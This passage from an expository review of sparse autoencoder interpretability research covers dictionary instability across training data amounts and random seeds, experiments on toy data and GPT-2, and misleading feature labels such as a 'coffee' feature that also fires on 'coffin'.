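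The amount of training data also affects which entries a sparse autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on the activations of 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the entries matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Selecting activations that were far apart, rather than at random, usually gave entries that were easier to describe, but it made reconstruction worse.

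Ghosh and colleagues proved that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge if several conditions hold. More data does not guarantee two of these conditions, which are that training finds the best solution and that there is only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its entries.

### Why an unstable dictionary can describe general features

Features specific to single examples could cause this instability, because each autoencoder might pick up a different selection of them. But a dictionary can also be unstable when every feature is general. Suppose a model has many features in one plane. An activation of (1, 1) in that plane could be the sum of a feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or a single feature along the diagonal. Several sets of directions may then reconstruct the data about equally well, and the random seed determines which set the autoencoder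 finds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread across the space and 20 confined to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features, so each feature should appear in about 8% of the examples, and all are therefore general. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Their entries for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

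Gerasimov and colleagues then trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of the entries in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable entries often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, less than half the rate for stable entries. That rate would still amount to 1.8 million of the billion training tokens, so a typical unstable entry is far from specific to one example. Removing unstable entries did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones.

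The unstable entries from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another, as expected from the example of the plane. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable entries. Subspaces of that size are likely to overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not apply to every unstable entry.

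Instability still provides some information about the network. When researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few entries were stable. However, stability doesn't prove that a feature is general. In the toy networks that stored each training example at the corner of a polygon, any autoencoder that worked well would probably find the same corners, so its entries would be stable even though each was specific to one example. Researchers have to test whether an entry is general by checking whether it responds to new inputs that share the property it appears to represent.

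### Labels that fit only the usual examples

Dictionaries are too large to inspect by hand, so another language model usually writes a label for each entry after reading texts that activate it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels for a GPT-2 with random weights could also score well, so a good score does not show that the entry represents anything the network learned.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked feature labels in published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" activated on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature labelled as being about Morocco also activated on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as being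 about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

The coffee label went wrong in much the same way as a truth probe trained only on ally trials. Most text containing "coff" is about coffee, so the labelling model probably could not tell from its examples whether the entry responded to the word fragment or the drink. The label fails to transfer, but the entry itself may be general, since it responds to the same string of letters in many contexts and suppressing it has the expected effect.

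Labels can also suggest distinctions that the entries don't make. One layer had five entries with labels related to coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five entries responded. The entry with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups, so a user who picked one of these entries by its label could easily pick the wrong one. Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand, so their results show that labels can be badly wrong but not how often.
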